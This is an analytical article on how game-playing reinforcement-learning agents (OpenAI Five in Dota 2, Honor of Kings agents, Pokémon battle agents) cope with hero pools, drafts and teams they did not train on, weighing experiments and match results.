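OpenAI also ran a smaller experiment on pool size, and its result looks much more hopeful. Berner and colleagues trained separate agents from scratch with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, and compared how quickly they improved. To compare them fairly, they tested every agent with only the smallest set, which had five heroes. They defined the speedup of a run as

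speedup = (versions the baseline needed to reach a given skill) / (versions this run needed).

With 80 heroes instead of the baseline 17, the speedup was about 0.8, so early training progressed about 20% more slowly. Berner and colleagues conclude that an agent trained on the larger pool with the resources of Rerun might reach a similar level with about 20% more training time. Rerun was a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in two months after settling on the project's final design, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. By the paper's definition, a speedup of 0.8 means 25% more time (1/0.8 = 1.25), which would have added about two weeks to Rerun's training.

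This slowdown is surprisingly small. Each hero appears on a given team in 29% of draws from a pool of 17, but only 6% of draws from a pool of 80. The 80-hero agent therefore got about a fifth as much practice with each of the five test heroes, yet it learned nearly as fast. Most of what an agent learns early must be useful with any hero, such as collecting gold, attacking buildings and staying alive.

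The choice of test heroes makes the result harder to interpret. If a team can't have the same hero twice, five test heroes allow only one matchup, with the same five on both sides. Random drafts produce that matchup about once in 38 million games with a pool of 17 and once in 580 trillion with a pool of 80, so neither agent is likely to have practised it. The experiment is some evidence that skill transfers to new combinations of familiar heroes.

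The test provides no evidence about how agents play unfamiliar heroes, because every agent had trained with all five test heroes. It also doesn't measure how well the 80-hero agent played the other 75, since the score depended only on play with the test heroes.

The five-hero run trained on exactly the games used in the test, which should have given it an advantage, but it did much worse than the others for its first 4,000 versions. Berner and colleagues think the likely cause was some instability in that one run, though they didn't investigate it in detail, so the result is weak evidence that varied lineups help exploration.

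OpenAI's researchers also warn that the slowdown could get worse later in training. In other small experiments, they tracked agents up to a rating of 175. A simple hand-written script scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. An agent rated about eight points above its opponent wins 80% of the time, so an agent at 175 is far below professional level. The differences between heroes may matter much more among players who have mastered the basics.

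Team members had discussed a trial with about 80 heroes in the Reddit session, probably the same experiment. One of nadipity's colleagues, Jonathan Raiman, wrote that they had seen "high growth" on heroes the agent had never encountered, but called this anecdotal. He pointed out that skill is hard to measure with a larger pool without good reference opponents who can play those heroes.

### Why did the new heroes lag behind?

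The two results are consistent because the agents had different amounts of prior training. In the experiment, all 80 heroes were new at the same time, so an agent that played one of them badly faced opponents that were equally bad. In the 25-hero attempt, OpenAI added the seven heroes to a run in which the agent had already practised the others for months. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

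OpenAI hadn't had time to find the cause when it published its account, but it offered three hypotheses.

The network may have been too small for 25 heroes. OpenAI had more than tripled the network's size in August 2018, but the September surgery barely enlarged it. If capacity was the problem, play with the heroes would probably have stopped improving at some level, or play with the old heroes would have got worse as play with the new ones got better. OpenAI doesn't mention either.

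Another possibility is that the larger pool needed better matchmaking. OpenAI doesn't explain what it meant by this, but random draws from a mixed pool would often be unbalanced. One side might get four of the new heroes and the other none, and the agent would learn little from a game that the draw had mostly decided. The agent also couldn't easily avoid the new heroes, because if the system drew all 25 heroes equally often, only about one game in 75 would have had none of the seven new ones.

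The third hypothesis is that the new heroes needed more time. This best fits OpenAI's remark that these heroes were still improving. If it's right, 17 was just the number of heroes ready by April 2019, and we can infer little from it about the limits of the method.

Later papers describe the attempt in harsher terms. Citing OpenAI's post, Tencent's researchers write in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it resulted in "unacceptably slow training and degraded AI performance", even with thousands of GPUs. The post says that learning was too slow for the deadline, but it doesn't say that performance got worse, and it calls the problems "fundamentally solvable". Tencent's researchers also report that random lineups caused "learning collapse" in their own experiments. This is separate evidence that large pools are hard, though the researchers had an incentive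 to emphasise the difficulty because their paper offers a solution. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still attributes the 17-hero limit to the complexity of training with a broad pool.

In the Reddit session, another of nadipity's colleagues wrote that the team also had little incentive to add heroes, given the engineering work each one required. The colleague said that most heroes in the larger pools had quickly reached about 3,000 to 5,000 MMR. The team took this as a sign that skills transferred between heroes without an enormous increase in computation, but it hadn't fully validated the idea. By the percentiles that OpenAI published in 2018, 2,500 MMR was slightly below the median player and 4,000 was around the 90th percentile, so some of these heroes may have been far from expert level.

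### How many times did it play each lineup?

OpenAI states that the final agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. It doesn't say how many games this was or how often each lineup came up, but a rough estimate is possible. At 45 minutes a game,

45,000 years × 525,960 minutes per year / 45 minutes ≈ 530 million games.

Here is what that many games would mean for pools of different sizes, if every lineup were equally likely and no hero could appear on both sides:

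| Heroes in the pool | Possible lineups | Average games per lineup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 4.9 million | 107 |
| 18 | 11 million | 48 |
| 25 | 824 million | 0.64 |
| 40 | 214 billion | 0.0025 |
| 126 | 4.85 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00000001 |

The agent would have played every lineup many times with a pool of 17 heroes, but only about one in every 90 million possible lineups with a pool of 126. With the larger pool, only about three games in all of training would have repeated an earlier lineup.

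The figure of 107 could easily be too high. If the main training run drew the two teams independently, as the pool-size experiment did, only about 13% of games had ten different heroes, and each of the 4.9 million lineups appeared in about 14 games on average. All but a handful would still have appeared at least once.

OpenAI's 45,000 years of training could also be hero-years, which count each of a team's five heroes separately. They are probably years of games, because The Register gave the training rate in June 2018 as 180 years of games a day, or 900 hero-years, and OpenAI used the smaller number. If the 45,000 were hero-years, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large. If lineups were also drawn independently, there would have been fewer than three games per lineup on average, and about 6% of lineups would never have come up.

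The hero pool also changed during training. About 10,000 of the 45,000 years of play came before The International in 2018, and some of the later years were spent trying to expand the pool to 25 heroes.

Even so, the final agent had probably played nearly every lineup its human opponents could choose, so its record against them is weak evidence about how it would have handled lineups it had never played.

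The abandoned 25-hero pool comes closer to such a test. At OpenAI's average rate of 250 years of play a day, a month of training with all 25 heroes would have covered only about a tenth of the possible lineups. The agent still reached the 95th percentile with the new heroes, so it can't have needed to practise each lineup to play well. But OpenAI doesn't say how it measured that rating, or whether it included games against people who had drafted to beat the new heroes.

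## What happened when people chose OpenAI Five's lineups?

Berner and colleagues list eight games that OpenAI Five played against strong human teams in August 2018. It won three of the five games in which a drafting program picked its heroes and lost all three in which people picked them. Those three losses may reflect a weakness caused by training on random drafts, but the opponents, the rules and the agent itself also changed between the games, and the agent later won with lineups that its program hadn't picked.

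### How the drafting program worked

OpenAI trained the agent to play whatever heroes it got, so it never learned to pick them. In late June 2018, the developers gave the network an extra output that estimates the probability of winning from the current state of the game, because they wanted to see what the agent was predicting. OpenAI recalls that when they later turned to drafting, they realised this output could rate a draft. On the first frame, games differ little except in their heroes, so the estimate at that moment measures the strength of the lineup. In a week, the developers made an artificial first frame for each of the 11 million lineups in the 18-hero pool and wrote a program to search for the best draft.

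The network learned these estimates from self-play. It trained on half-minute pieces of play, most of which ended long before anybody won. For the last piece of a game, it learned to predict 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For an earlier piece, it learned to match its own estimate at the end of that piece. Over many games, information about who won spread back to the opening frame. The resulting estimates of w(c) are for games against copies of the agent, so they include nothing about how people play.

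The program chose heroes using minimax, a standard method for two-player games that picks the move with the best worst case. Suppose the agent has one pick left and its opponents will then make the last pick. Depending on their reply, its chance of winning is 56% to 60% if it takes Sniper and 50% to 75% if it takes Viper. Minimax chooses Sniper because its worst case is 56%, compared with 50% for Viper.

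The same rule works for the whole draft. Let V(d) be the value of a draft d to the agent:

- V(d) = the predicted win probability, if d contains all ten heroes
- V(d) = the largest V(d + h), on the agent's turn
- V(d) = the smallest V(d + h), on its opponents' turn

Here h is any hero still available. The program starts from the finished lineups and works backwards. Since the same two lineups can be picked in 14,400 different orders, storing each value once saves a lot of work. Irpan (2019), a researcher who blogged about the matches, points out that a pool of 17 is small enough for this brute-force approach but the full roster isn't. Drafting programs for larger pools search only part of the tree of possible drafts.

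The program computed each hero pick immediately. At the April 2019 match against the world champions, OG, the OpenAI developer Brooke Chan explained that the pauses between its picks were artificial and kept it from rushing the human players, according to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019).

Minimax also makes the on-screen predictions easy to misread, because the agent's predicted chance of winning can't fall during a draft, however good its opponents are. The agent always takes the hero with the highest value, so its own picks leave V unchanged. Its opponents' picks leave V unchanged if they are the best available by the agent's estimates and raise it otherwise, even if those estimates are wrong.

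### The draft against OG

Before anyone picked a hero in the first game against OG, the program estimated the agent's chance of winning at 52.8%. Much of this small edge came from playing on the Radiant side, one of the map's two starting positions. Berner and colleagues report that, before any picks, the program estimated Radiant's chance of winning at 54% when Radiant picked first and 53% when it picked second. One of nadipity's colleagues gave a similar figure for actual self-play, in which Radiant won 55–56% of games with the same heroes on both sides.

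OG picked first, and the agent's predicted chance of winning jumped to 65.1%. The Game Haus identifies the hero as Earthshaker and gives the figure shown on the stream as 64.3%. The agent then made two picks, and OG's second and third heroes raised the agent's chance slightly. OG's last two picks were the best available by the program's estimate, so they left the predicted chance unchanged. The figure on the stream at the end of the draft was 67.6%. Player.One lists the final teams as Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet and Sven for the agent, and Earthshaker, Witch Doctor, Viper, Shadow Fiend and Riki for OG.

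Earthshaker alone accounts for most of the rise, but OG may not have made a mistake. The agent valued this hero less than people do because the agent had trouble with Fissure. In the Reddit session with OpenAI's team, a commenter said that the agent couldn't see the wall that Fissure raises and noticed it only when a hero failed to move as expected, and a team member agreed. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a 2018 game in which a well-timed Fissure blocked one of the agent's heroes, which stood still instead of trying to escape.

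In self-play, the agent used Earthshaker's Fissure badly and also responded to it badly. A person playing Earthshaker benefits from the bad responses without making the same errors. The program's low value for Earthshaker was therefore reasonable for deciding whether the agent should play the hero, but probably too low for judging an opponent's Earthshaker. The program used the same estimates for both, so OG's real chances after the pick may have been better than the 35% it implied.

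Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, raises a similar problem, even though the program rated him a good pick. Berner and colleagues remark that people and OpenAI Five play him very differently. OG sent Riki to the middle lane as part of an unusual plan. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* says the plan was meant to exploit the agent's perceived weakness against early ambushes and randomness. The program's estimate was for a game in which a copy of the agent played Riki, so it couldn't account for this plan.

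Some of the program's valuations matched those of the Dota 2 community. It rated Sniper highly within the pool and estimated that Radiant has an advantage.

The agent won the game in 38 minutes. About 18 minutes in, it announced a 95% chance of winning, although the game looked even to the commentators. Within two minutes it had broken into OG's base. Berner and colleagues later had their second agent, Rerun, predict the winner from a replay of the game. As Rerun improved, its predictions approached the original agent's, which suggests that the estimates weren't specific to one training run. But both agents had learned only from self-play, so they could misjudge human players in the same way.

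### The 2018 Benchmark

OpenAI first showed the drafting program in public on 5 August 2018, at an event called the Benchmark. The human team was Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. All five ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four had played professionally. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, whereas a normal game gives each team a single courier that can die.

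After the first draft, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 95%, though human observers thought the teams were about even. The agent won in under 22 minutes. After the second draft, its predicted chance was 76.2%, and it won in under 25 minutes.

An ordinary draft between two copies of the agent would have ended with each side's estimated chance of winning close to 50%. If the program's estimate started at about the same value as in 2019, the human team's picks in the first game lowered that team's estimated chance by roughly 40 percentage points. Experts saw no such gap between the lineups. They may have misjudged the heroes, or the estimate may have been right only for games between copies of the agent.

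The results can't settle this, because the agent might also have won with an even lineup. Its predictions could even be too low against people. One of nadipity's colleagues said that the agent greatly undervalued a push by all five heroes because in training it only saw copies of itself defend against one, and they defended better than people did.

For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a team that would put the agent at a disadvantage. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* describes the lineup as a greedy team made up entirely of "cores", the heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. A normal team also has supports, who help the cores and need less gold. Before the game, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 2.9%. It rose to 17% at one point, but the agent lost after almost 36 minutes.

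### Was game 3 a failure to generalise?

The strangeness of the lineup people chose is unlikely to fully explain why the agent played badly with it, because OpenAI trained the agent on randomly drafted teams. All the heroes came from the 18-hero pool, so random drafting could have produced the lineup. Random drafting also ignores roles, so it produces badly balanced teams far more often than people do. If we count Crystal Maiden, Earthshaker, Lich, Lion and Witch Doctor as the supports among the 18 heroes that OpenAI listed, about 15% of random teams have no support, and more than a quarter of training games would have had such a team on at least one side. The agent had therefore seen many teams without supports, even though people rarely pick them.

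The agent may still never have played that exact lineup. By the same rough estimate as for the final agent, it had played an average of at most about ten games per lineup by late August, and fewer by the Benchmark. Even if it hadn't practiced with this lineup, it had enough experience with similar ones for its network to predict a heavy defeat.

The prediction is good evidence that the audience had picked a bad team for this agent. If a copy of the agent with those heroes would lose 97% of its games to another copy, the human players didn't need special skill to win. PC Gamer also called the team an "awful composition", and the audience had been trying to pick one.

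But an accurate forecast of defeat doesn't show that the agent played the heroes well. The network learned its estimates from games in which the agent played both teams. If the agent always misplayed a team without supports, that would also lower the network's predictions for the team, as happened with Earthshaker. The 2.9% therefore reflects both how strong the lineup was and how well the agent had learned to play it.

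A single game can't separate them. A better player who could win 20% of games with the audience's team would still have an 80% chance of losing any one game. The agent would have had to lose 14 games in a row before the chance of that player doing the same fell below 5%.

It would have been useful to replay the same lineup many times with each side using it. If the agent won 3% of games with the audience's heroes, and the human team also won about 3% with them against the agent, the weakness of the lineup would explain nearly all of the agent's losses. If the human team won 30% instead, people would be getting much more out of the lineup than the agent did. Since the agent had just beaten these players twice, that would be a clear sign that it played this lineup poorly.

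Swapping sides still wouldn't show which half of the lineup caused the trouble, because the agent might also misplay the strong team. To find out, OpenAI could have kept the human opponents and both sets of heroes fixed and replaced the agent with another team, or with a copy of the agent that had extra practice on this lineup. If the replacement won more often, the difference would be a lower-bound estimate of how far the agent fell short because of what it hadn't learned. OpenAI reported neither experiment.

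One later game closely resembled the audience's test. In February 2019 the agent beat the professional team Alliance in 28 minutes in a game that Berner and colleagues label "reverse drafted", which presumably means that each side picked the other's heroes. This suggests that the later agent could cope with a team its opponents had picked. But the reverse draft also let the agent give Alliance a poor team, whereas the audience had weakened only one side.

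### The International and the later matches

At The International in late August 2018, the agent lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and then to a group of Chinese star players. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that a third party provided the lineups and that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reports instead that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on heroes to make the match balanced, and that the organisers wanted to save time. Either way, the agent lacked the advantage that its drafting program had given it at the Benchmark.

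Several other things had changed in the 17 days since then:

- **Opponents.** paiN was one of the top 18 teams in the world, and the Chinese players had each won about $1 million in tournaments on average. The Benchmark team was strong, but OpenAI described the new opponents as significantly better.
- **Couriers.** Each team now had one courier that could die. With five invulnerable ones, the agent had received a constant supply of healing items, which let it keep attacking when a normal team would have had to retreat.
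- **The game and the agent's inputs.** OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota 2 less than a week before the first match. It also removed some inputs that its own change log calls "cheating" observations.
- **Training settings.** In the final days, the developers repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how much each update alters the network. They were hoping for a surprise improvement. They later joked about this kind of frantic search as "designing skyscrapers".

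The agent had trained with the single courier for only six days. OpenAI expected the change to hurt its performance temporarily but didn't believe it caused the losses. The company instead blamed too little training, software bugs and the remaining hand-written rules, without giving a comparison to support this view. At the first match, The Register saw the agent hesitate outside the lair of the monster Roshan and cast powerful spells when few or no enemies were nearby. These mistakes fit a general lack of skill and don't obviously depend on the lineup.

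Other results that August also make the lineups look less important, because the agent lost even with drafts it rated as good. On 9 August it used its own drafts against Team Secret, which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the fourth-best team on the professional circuit. It won the first game and lost the next two. Brockman wrote that Secret had adjusted to the agent's style of play, and that the agent had also lost to several non-professional teams in the week before The International.

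The record of major matches from the Benchmark onwards, as given by Berner and colleagues, is more informative than any one event:

| Date | Opponents | How the agent got its heroes | Result for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | Own draft | 2 wins |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | Audience's choice | 1 loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Own draft | 1 win, 2 losses |
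| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese stars | Preset lineups | 2 losses |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Preset lineups from The International | 2 wins |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Own draft | 1 win |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Preset lineup from The International | 1 win |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Own draft | 1 win |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Same heroes for both teams | 2 wins |
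| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Own draft | 2 wins |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Reverse draft | 1 win |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Own draft | 2 wins |

From October 2018 the agent won all 12 games, including six in which it didn't draft its own heroes. Three of those six used preset lineups from The International. The two games with the same heroes on both sides are especially useful because neither team had better heroes than the other. The agent won both in under 28 minutes. By early 2019 it could beat professionals without help from its drafting program.

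The August games are weaker evidence that the choice of lineup mattered. The agent won three of eight games, all among the five in which it drafted its own lineup. If the draft had made no difference and the wins had fallen at random, all three would still have been among those five 18% of the time. The games also differed in opponents and rules. The draft may have mattered a great deal, but these results can't show how much.

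### What explains the win over OG?

OpenAI attributes the improvement between The International and the April 2019 match to eight times as much training compute. The new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games, but that somewhat overstates the improvement because they played on the latest release of Dota 2, which the old version had never trained on.

More training is the most likely main cause, but it wasn't the only change. OpenAI enlarged the network a few days after The International. It later added items and inputs, and let the network decide when to "buy back" (pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately). It also moved to new versions of the game, the last one eight days before the match. By then, the agent had trained with a single courier for months.

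The opponents differed too. OG were the reigning champions, but Irpan noted that GosuGamers ranked them 11th at the time. OG also chose an experimental plan for the first game. They lost the second more heavily, in under 21 minutes.

The draft gave the agent a further advantage. The Game Haus reports that the program's predictions favoured the agent throughout the drafts in the series. If its predicted chance of winning was 67.6% after each draft, a team no better than its opponents would, by these estimates, have won 2–0 about 46% of the time. The two wins over OG are therefore weak evidence that the agent played any given lineup better than the champions did. The games against SG Esports, in which both teams had identical heroes, are better evidence of its playing strength, although SG were not world champions.

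### Playing with human teammates

At the same event, OpenAI showed the agent playing alongside people. The commentators Sheever and Blitz joined one team, Capitalist and ODPixel joined the other, and copies of the agent controlled the remaining heroes. In training, copies of the same network had always controlled all five heroes on a team. OpenAI had considered a similar match for The International in 2018 but assumed that the agent would need special training. It was very surprised at how well the agent played without that training.

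Human teammates are a different kind of change from an unfamiliar draft, because the heroes can be the same as in training while their behaviour is new. A copy of the agent may start a fight expecting its teammates to join in, as other copies would, and find that a human teammate has gone elsewhere. Part of the explanation may be that each copy chooses actions for only one hero, based on what its team can see. It doesn't need its teammates to tell it their plans, and a human-controlled hero appears in its inputs like any other.

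OpenAI's testers said they felt supported by the agent, and Sheever recalled that a Viper on her team "gave his life for me at some point". But the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Both teams at the event mixed people with copies of the agent, so the match couldn't show how much weaker a mixed team was than five copies. When OpenAI opened the agent to the public a few days later, people could also play on its side. A team member said these games would help the team study how the agent's behaviour changed, which it hadn't yet fully researched.

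## How far does performance fall on lineups the agent never trained on?

In OpenAI Five's public matches, the opponents and rules changed along with the lineups, so it's hard to tell how much the lineups affected performance. Later, more controlled tests used smaller games. In Honor of Kings, an agent trained with one hero won 90% of its matches in the matchup it trained on, but none against some heroes it hadn't trained against. Performance seems to fall less in Pokémon, but those agents had first learned from human games that may have included some of the teams treated as new.

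### One hero against twenty

*Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a one-against-one version of Honor of Kings for researchers. Each side controls one hero from a pool of 20, which gives 400 matchups. A hand-written bot can play every hero, and the game's designers tuned it to Gold level, the third of eight ranks.

Wei and colleagues trained an agent to play the hero Diaochan against a bot playing the same hero, and it won about 90% of its test matches. They then gave the bot other heroes without changing the agent, with 98 matches for each matchup and five training runs. The win rate fell sharply, reaching zero against two heroes, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner.

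Chance can't explain falls of this size. With 98 matches, the random error on a 90% win rate is about six points either way. An agent with a true win rate above 3% would be very unlikely to lose 98 matches in a row.

It's less clear how much of the fall comes from the agent's lack of practice. Diaochan may be a poor choice against some heroes, however well the agent plays her. The bot also follows a different script for each hero, so changing its hero changed its behaviour.

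Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives some idea of how much a change of opponent alone can affect performance. The heroes stayed the same throughout. Agent A trained against the bot and won 91% of its matches against it. Agent B trained only against a frozen copy of A. It won every match against A but only 81% against the bot, and its results against the bot varied far more than A's (a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 3). B's 19-point drop is substantial but much smaller than a fall from 90% to zero.

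### The same buttons do different things

In a second experiment, the bot always played Diaochan and the agent had to control other heroes. Its win rate again fell sharply.

Playing a new hero should be harder for the agent than facing one. When only the opponent's hero is new, the agent may attack at the wrong time, but its own hero still works as it did in training. When its own hero is new, what it learned about the effects of its attacks may be wrong too.

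Each action in this environment consists of a button, a direction and a target. The buttons include "move", "normal attack" and up to four skills. The network has one output for "Skill 2", whichever hero it controls, but that skill might be a dash for one hero and a shield for another. An agent that has learned to escape by using Skill 2 to dash would, with the second hero, raise a shield and stay where it is. Heroes also win fights by using skills in a particular order, and an order learned for one hero may be useless for another.

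The inputs cause a related problem. The network receives 491 numbers about the game, including 11 that describe only Diaochan and seven that describe only Luna. If both sides always play Diaochan during training, Luna's numbers never carry any information, so the agent can't learn what they mean. When it first controls Luna, its response to them is more or less arbitrary.

Wei and colleagues call both drops in performance dramatic, and the agent failed completely with the same two heroes in both experiments. The results therefore don't clearly confirm that changing the agent's own hero is worse.

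The size of the fall also depends on which hero the agent trained with, so Diaochan's results are only one example. Wei and colleagues repeated the tests with agents trained on five different heroes. Those trained on Luna or Buzhihuowu coped better with new opponents, and the one trained on Buzhihuowu was the best at controlling other heroes.

### Training on five matchups

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies, multi-task training and distillation. In multi-task training, one agent played Diaochan against each of five heroes: Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. Another agent played each of those five against Diaochan. In distillation, they trained a specialist on each of the five matchups, then trained a single network to imitate all five. They tested the agents on 20 matchups, 15 of which were new.

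Both remedies helped, and win rates with or against Buzhihuowu rose to nearly 100%. But Buzhihuowu was one of the five training heroes, so this only shows that an agent can learn those matchups with practice. Since an agent could win almost every match against Buzhihuowu, any losses by the Diaochan-only agent in that matchup came from insufficient learning rather than a weak hero.

The evidence on the 15 new matchups is less encouraging. Wei and colleagues write that both remedies improved results in every test, but they also report that the win rate with or against Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner stayed at zero. The two statements can't both be strictly true, and the one about zero win rates is more specific.

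A win rate of zero also doesn't show whether an agent has improved, since one that used to lose in two minutes and now nearly wins still scores zero. Likewise, two agents that win every match against Buzhihuowu may differ a lot in skill. Wei and colleagues therefore released opponents of several strengths, so that researchers can choose one that the agent sometimes beats.

These were small experiments. An agent in this environment stops improving after about ten hours on roughly a thousand processor cores and one GPU. Five training matchups also give an agent little basis for generalising to 20 heroes, so the zeros don't show how an agent would perform after training on a much larger pool.

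### From one Pokémon team to 64

Angliss and colleagues studied how much worse an agent gets with a team it knows, and how much better with teams it doesn't know, when it trains with more teams. They trained agents on sets of teams of different sizes, with each larger set including the teams in the smaller ones.

Two agents then played each other. In one test, both used the single team that all the agents had practised. In the other, both used teams drawn at random for each game from a list that none of the agents had used in self-play.

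The first version of the study (2025) used sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, with 100 games per comparison and four held-out teams. For the 2026 version, Angliss and colleagues used sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, with 1,000 games per comparison and 72 held-out teams. They also averaged over five training runs, each with its own selection of teams. The table gives the win rate of the agent trained on fewer teams.

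| Agents compared, 2025 | Shared team | Held-out teams | Agents compared, 2026 | Shared team | Held-out teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 v 3 teams | 79% | 55% | 1 v 4 teams | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| 1 v 10 teams | 83% | 34% | 1 v 16 teams | 74.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 v 30 teams | 92% | 33% | 1 v 64 teams | 69.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 v 10 teams | 68% | 30% | 4 v 16 teams | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| 3 v 30 teams | 82% | 33% | 4 v 64 teams | 67.2% | 42.2% |
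| 10 v 30 teams | 60% | 55% | 16 v 64 teams | 64.4% | 43.6% |

In both versions, the one-team agent easily beat the agent trained on the most teams when they played with the team they shared, and lost two games in three on new teams. But training on more teams seems to have hurt play on the shared team much less in the later version. The one-team agent won 92% of those games against the 30-team agent in 2025 but only 70% against the 64-team agent in 2026, even though the 64-team agent had twice as many teams to learn. The 2025 result may have come from a lucky training run or an unusual team. Angliss and colleagues also more than doubled the number of human games the agents learned from, which may explain some of the difference.

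In the 2025 results, the agent trained on 10 teams beat the agent trained on 30 teams 55–45 on new teams, which left it unclear whether more variety keeps helping. This was weak evidence, because two equally good agents would end up at least that far apart in more than a third of 100-game tests. In 2026, the agent trained on the most teams beat every other agent on new teams. It won 56.4% of its games against the 16-team agent, with an error of about three percentage points, so the benefit of variety continued up to at least 64 teams.

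These percentages don't measure how far either agent's play deteriorated, because both faced unfamiliar teams. The 64-team agent could have played the new teams badly and still won 67% of its games if the one-team agent played them even worse.

A fixed opponent gives a better idea of an agent's level. In 2025, Angliss and colleagues also tested every agent against a hand-written bot, using teams from the agent's own training set. The strongest agents trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams won 78, 66, 75 and 62 of their 100 games, respectively. The team sets differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the decline is much smaller than a 92–8 defeat suggests. The 30-team agent was still fairly competent, but its opponent in that match was a specialist. Running the same test with held-out teams would measure the fall in performance directly.

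How much the trade-off matters depends on who picks the agent's team. Players in official tournaments keep the same six Pokémon throughout, so a tournament agent could train with one team and vary only its opponents' teams. Because Angliss and colleagues varied the agent's and opponents' teams together, their results don't show whether an agent that always used one team but trained against 64 would keep most of the specialist's advantage.

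### How new were the held-out teams?

Four held-out teams are too few to support a general claim about Pokémon teams. They allow only 16 pairings, so a 100-game test mostly repeats the same few matchups.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's win rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging over four teams then leaves a standard error of 10 points, however many games the agents play. Adding the randomness of 100 games gives the 30-team agent's 67% a 95% interval of about 45% to 89%. The same calculation for 72 teams and 1,000 games gives an interval of about 61% to 72%. The 2026 experiment is much better evidence, more because of its additional teams than its additional games.

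Another Pokémon study shows how much results can depend on a small pool. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) used 18,000 self-play games to rate 648 human-built teams, and also ranked 16 of these teams by playing them only against each other. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since half of the 648 teams had played 48 games or fewer. But Yu concludes that success against these 16 teams depended largely on the particular matchups and less on a team's general strength.

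Angliss and colleagues checked how closely their 72 held-out teams resembled the training teams. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many Pokémon species two teams shared and whether those Pokémon had the same items, moves and other settings. The average score was between 0.51 and 0.56 in each of the five runs, which they take as support for the test.

An average similarity of about 0.5 also means that the held-out teams had a lot in common with the training teams. The closest match in each run scored about 0.95, so at least one held-out team was nearly a copy of a training team. Win rates on the least similar teams would be useful to know, because an opponent trying to surprise the agent would pick those teams.

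A bigger complication is that the strongest agents first learned by imitating human players from recorded games, more than 700,000 of them in the 2026 version. They then practised by self-play with their assigned 1 to 64 teams. The benchmark takes its teams from a public collection of successful tournament teams. People in the recorded games may have used some of the same ones, so the held-out teams are only known to be absent from self-play.

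Even the one-team agent's training data probably included human games with many different teams. This may partly explain why it still won a third of its games on new teams, while the Diaochan agent, which had no such training on other heroes, sometimes won none. A one-team agent trained without human data would better test how well self-play alone generalises.

### Teams that people choose

Pokémon Showdown is a website where people battle with teams they choose themselves. Researchers can test an agent against those teams on the site's ranked ladder, but they can't control which teams or opponents it faces.

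Yu trained an agent by self-play on 663 human-built teams and entered it on the VGC ladder. It used 16 teams from the same public collection, so most or all of its own teams were familiar, but its opponents' teams could be new. It won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets (59%) against players rated about 1320 on average, and its own rating settled at 1350–1400. In another run, using the teams that had done best in self-play, it won 56% of 142 sets, so stronger teams didn't seem to help.

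Yu's agent also won 64% of its games in 83 private challenges, 52 of which used the challengers' own teams. The challengers were volunteers, so this figure is hard to compare with the ladder result. Yu says online play only partly tests how well the agent generalises across different kinds of team.

One part of the system explicitly deals with a shift between training and human play. Players distribute points among a Pokémon's speed, attack and other stats, and opponents can't see the distribution. In training, Yu drew these hidden stats from the same range the agent considers when it guesses them, but people also use combinations outside that range.

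For the ladder, Yu therefore turned on an extra check. If a Pokémon moves earlier than any of the agent's guesses would allow, the agent tries other speeds until it finds some that fit. This works because the rules connect the hidden speed to move order, which the agent can see, but the agent gets no such simple clue about an unfamiliar strategy.

Yu's agent also searches before each move, using a simulator to predict the results of different choices. Its network was weak without this search. A simple search program with a hand-written scoring rule beat the networks 71% of the time and won 60.5% of its games against an agent built with Angliss and colleagues' method.

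Search could be especially helpful with new teams, because a simulator applies the rules correctly to any legal combination of Pokémon, whereas a network has to learn how each combination works. Angliss and colleagues suspect that predicting outcomes for so many teams may be too much for their network. It is therefore plausible that search generalises better, but Yu's comparisons used familiar teams and can't confirm this.

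Other Pokémon agents have played people in the singles format, where each side has one Pokémon active at a time instead of VGC's two. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose moves and then looks ahead to compare them. The agent won 84% of its games against the strongest hand-written bot and reached an estimated ladder rating of 1300–1500. According to Yu, another agent, Metamon, reached human level on the singles ladder after learning from human games and its own.

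These ratings show that both agents could handle at least some of the teams people bring, but not how much performance fell on unfamiliar teams, because the opponent changes along with the team in every ladder game. A new team is also hard to define for a language model, which may have read about thousands of them.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Random held-out teams test an agent in unfamiliar situations, but those situations aren't chosen to make it lose. Exploiters, which are agents trained solely to beat one fixed agent, are a tougher test. In 2025, Angliss and colleagues found that their exploiters were as successful against agents trained on 3, 10 and 30 teams as against the agent trained on one team.

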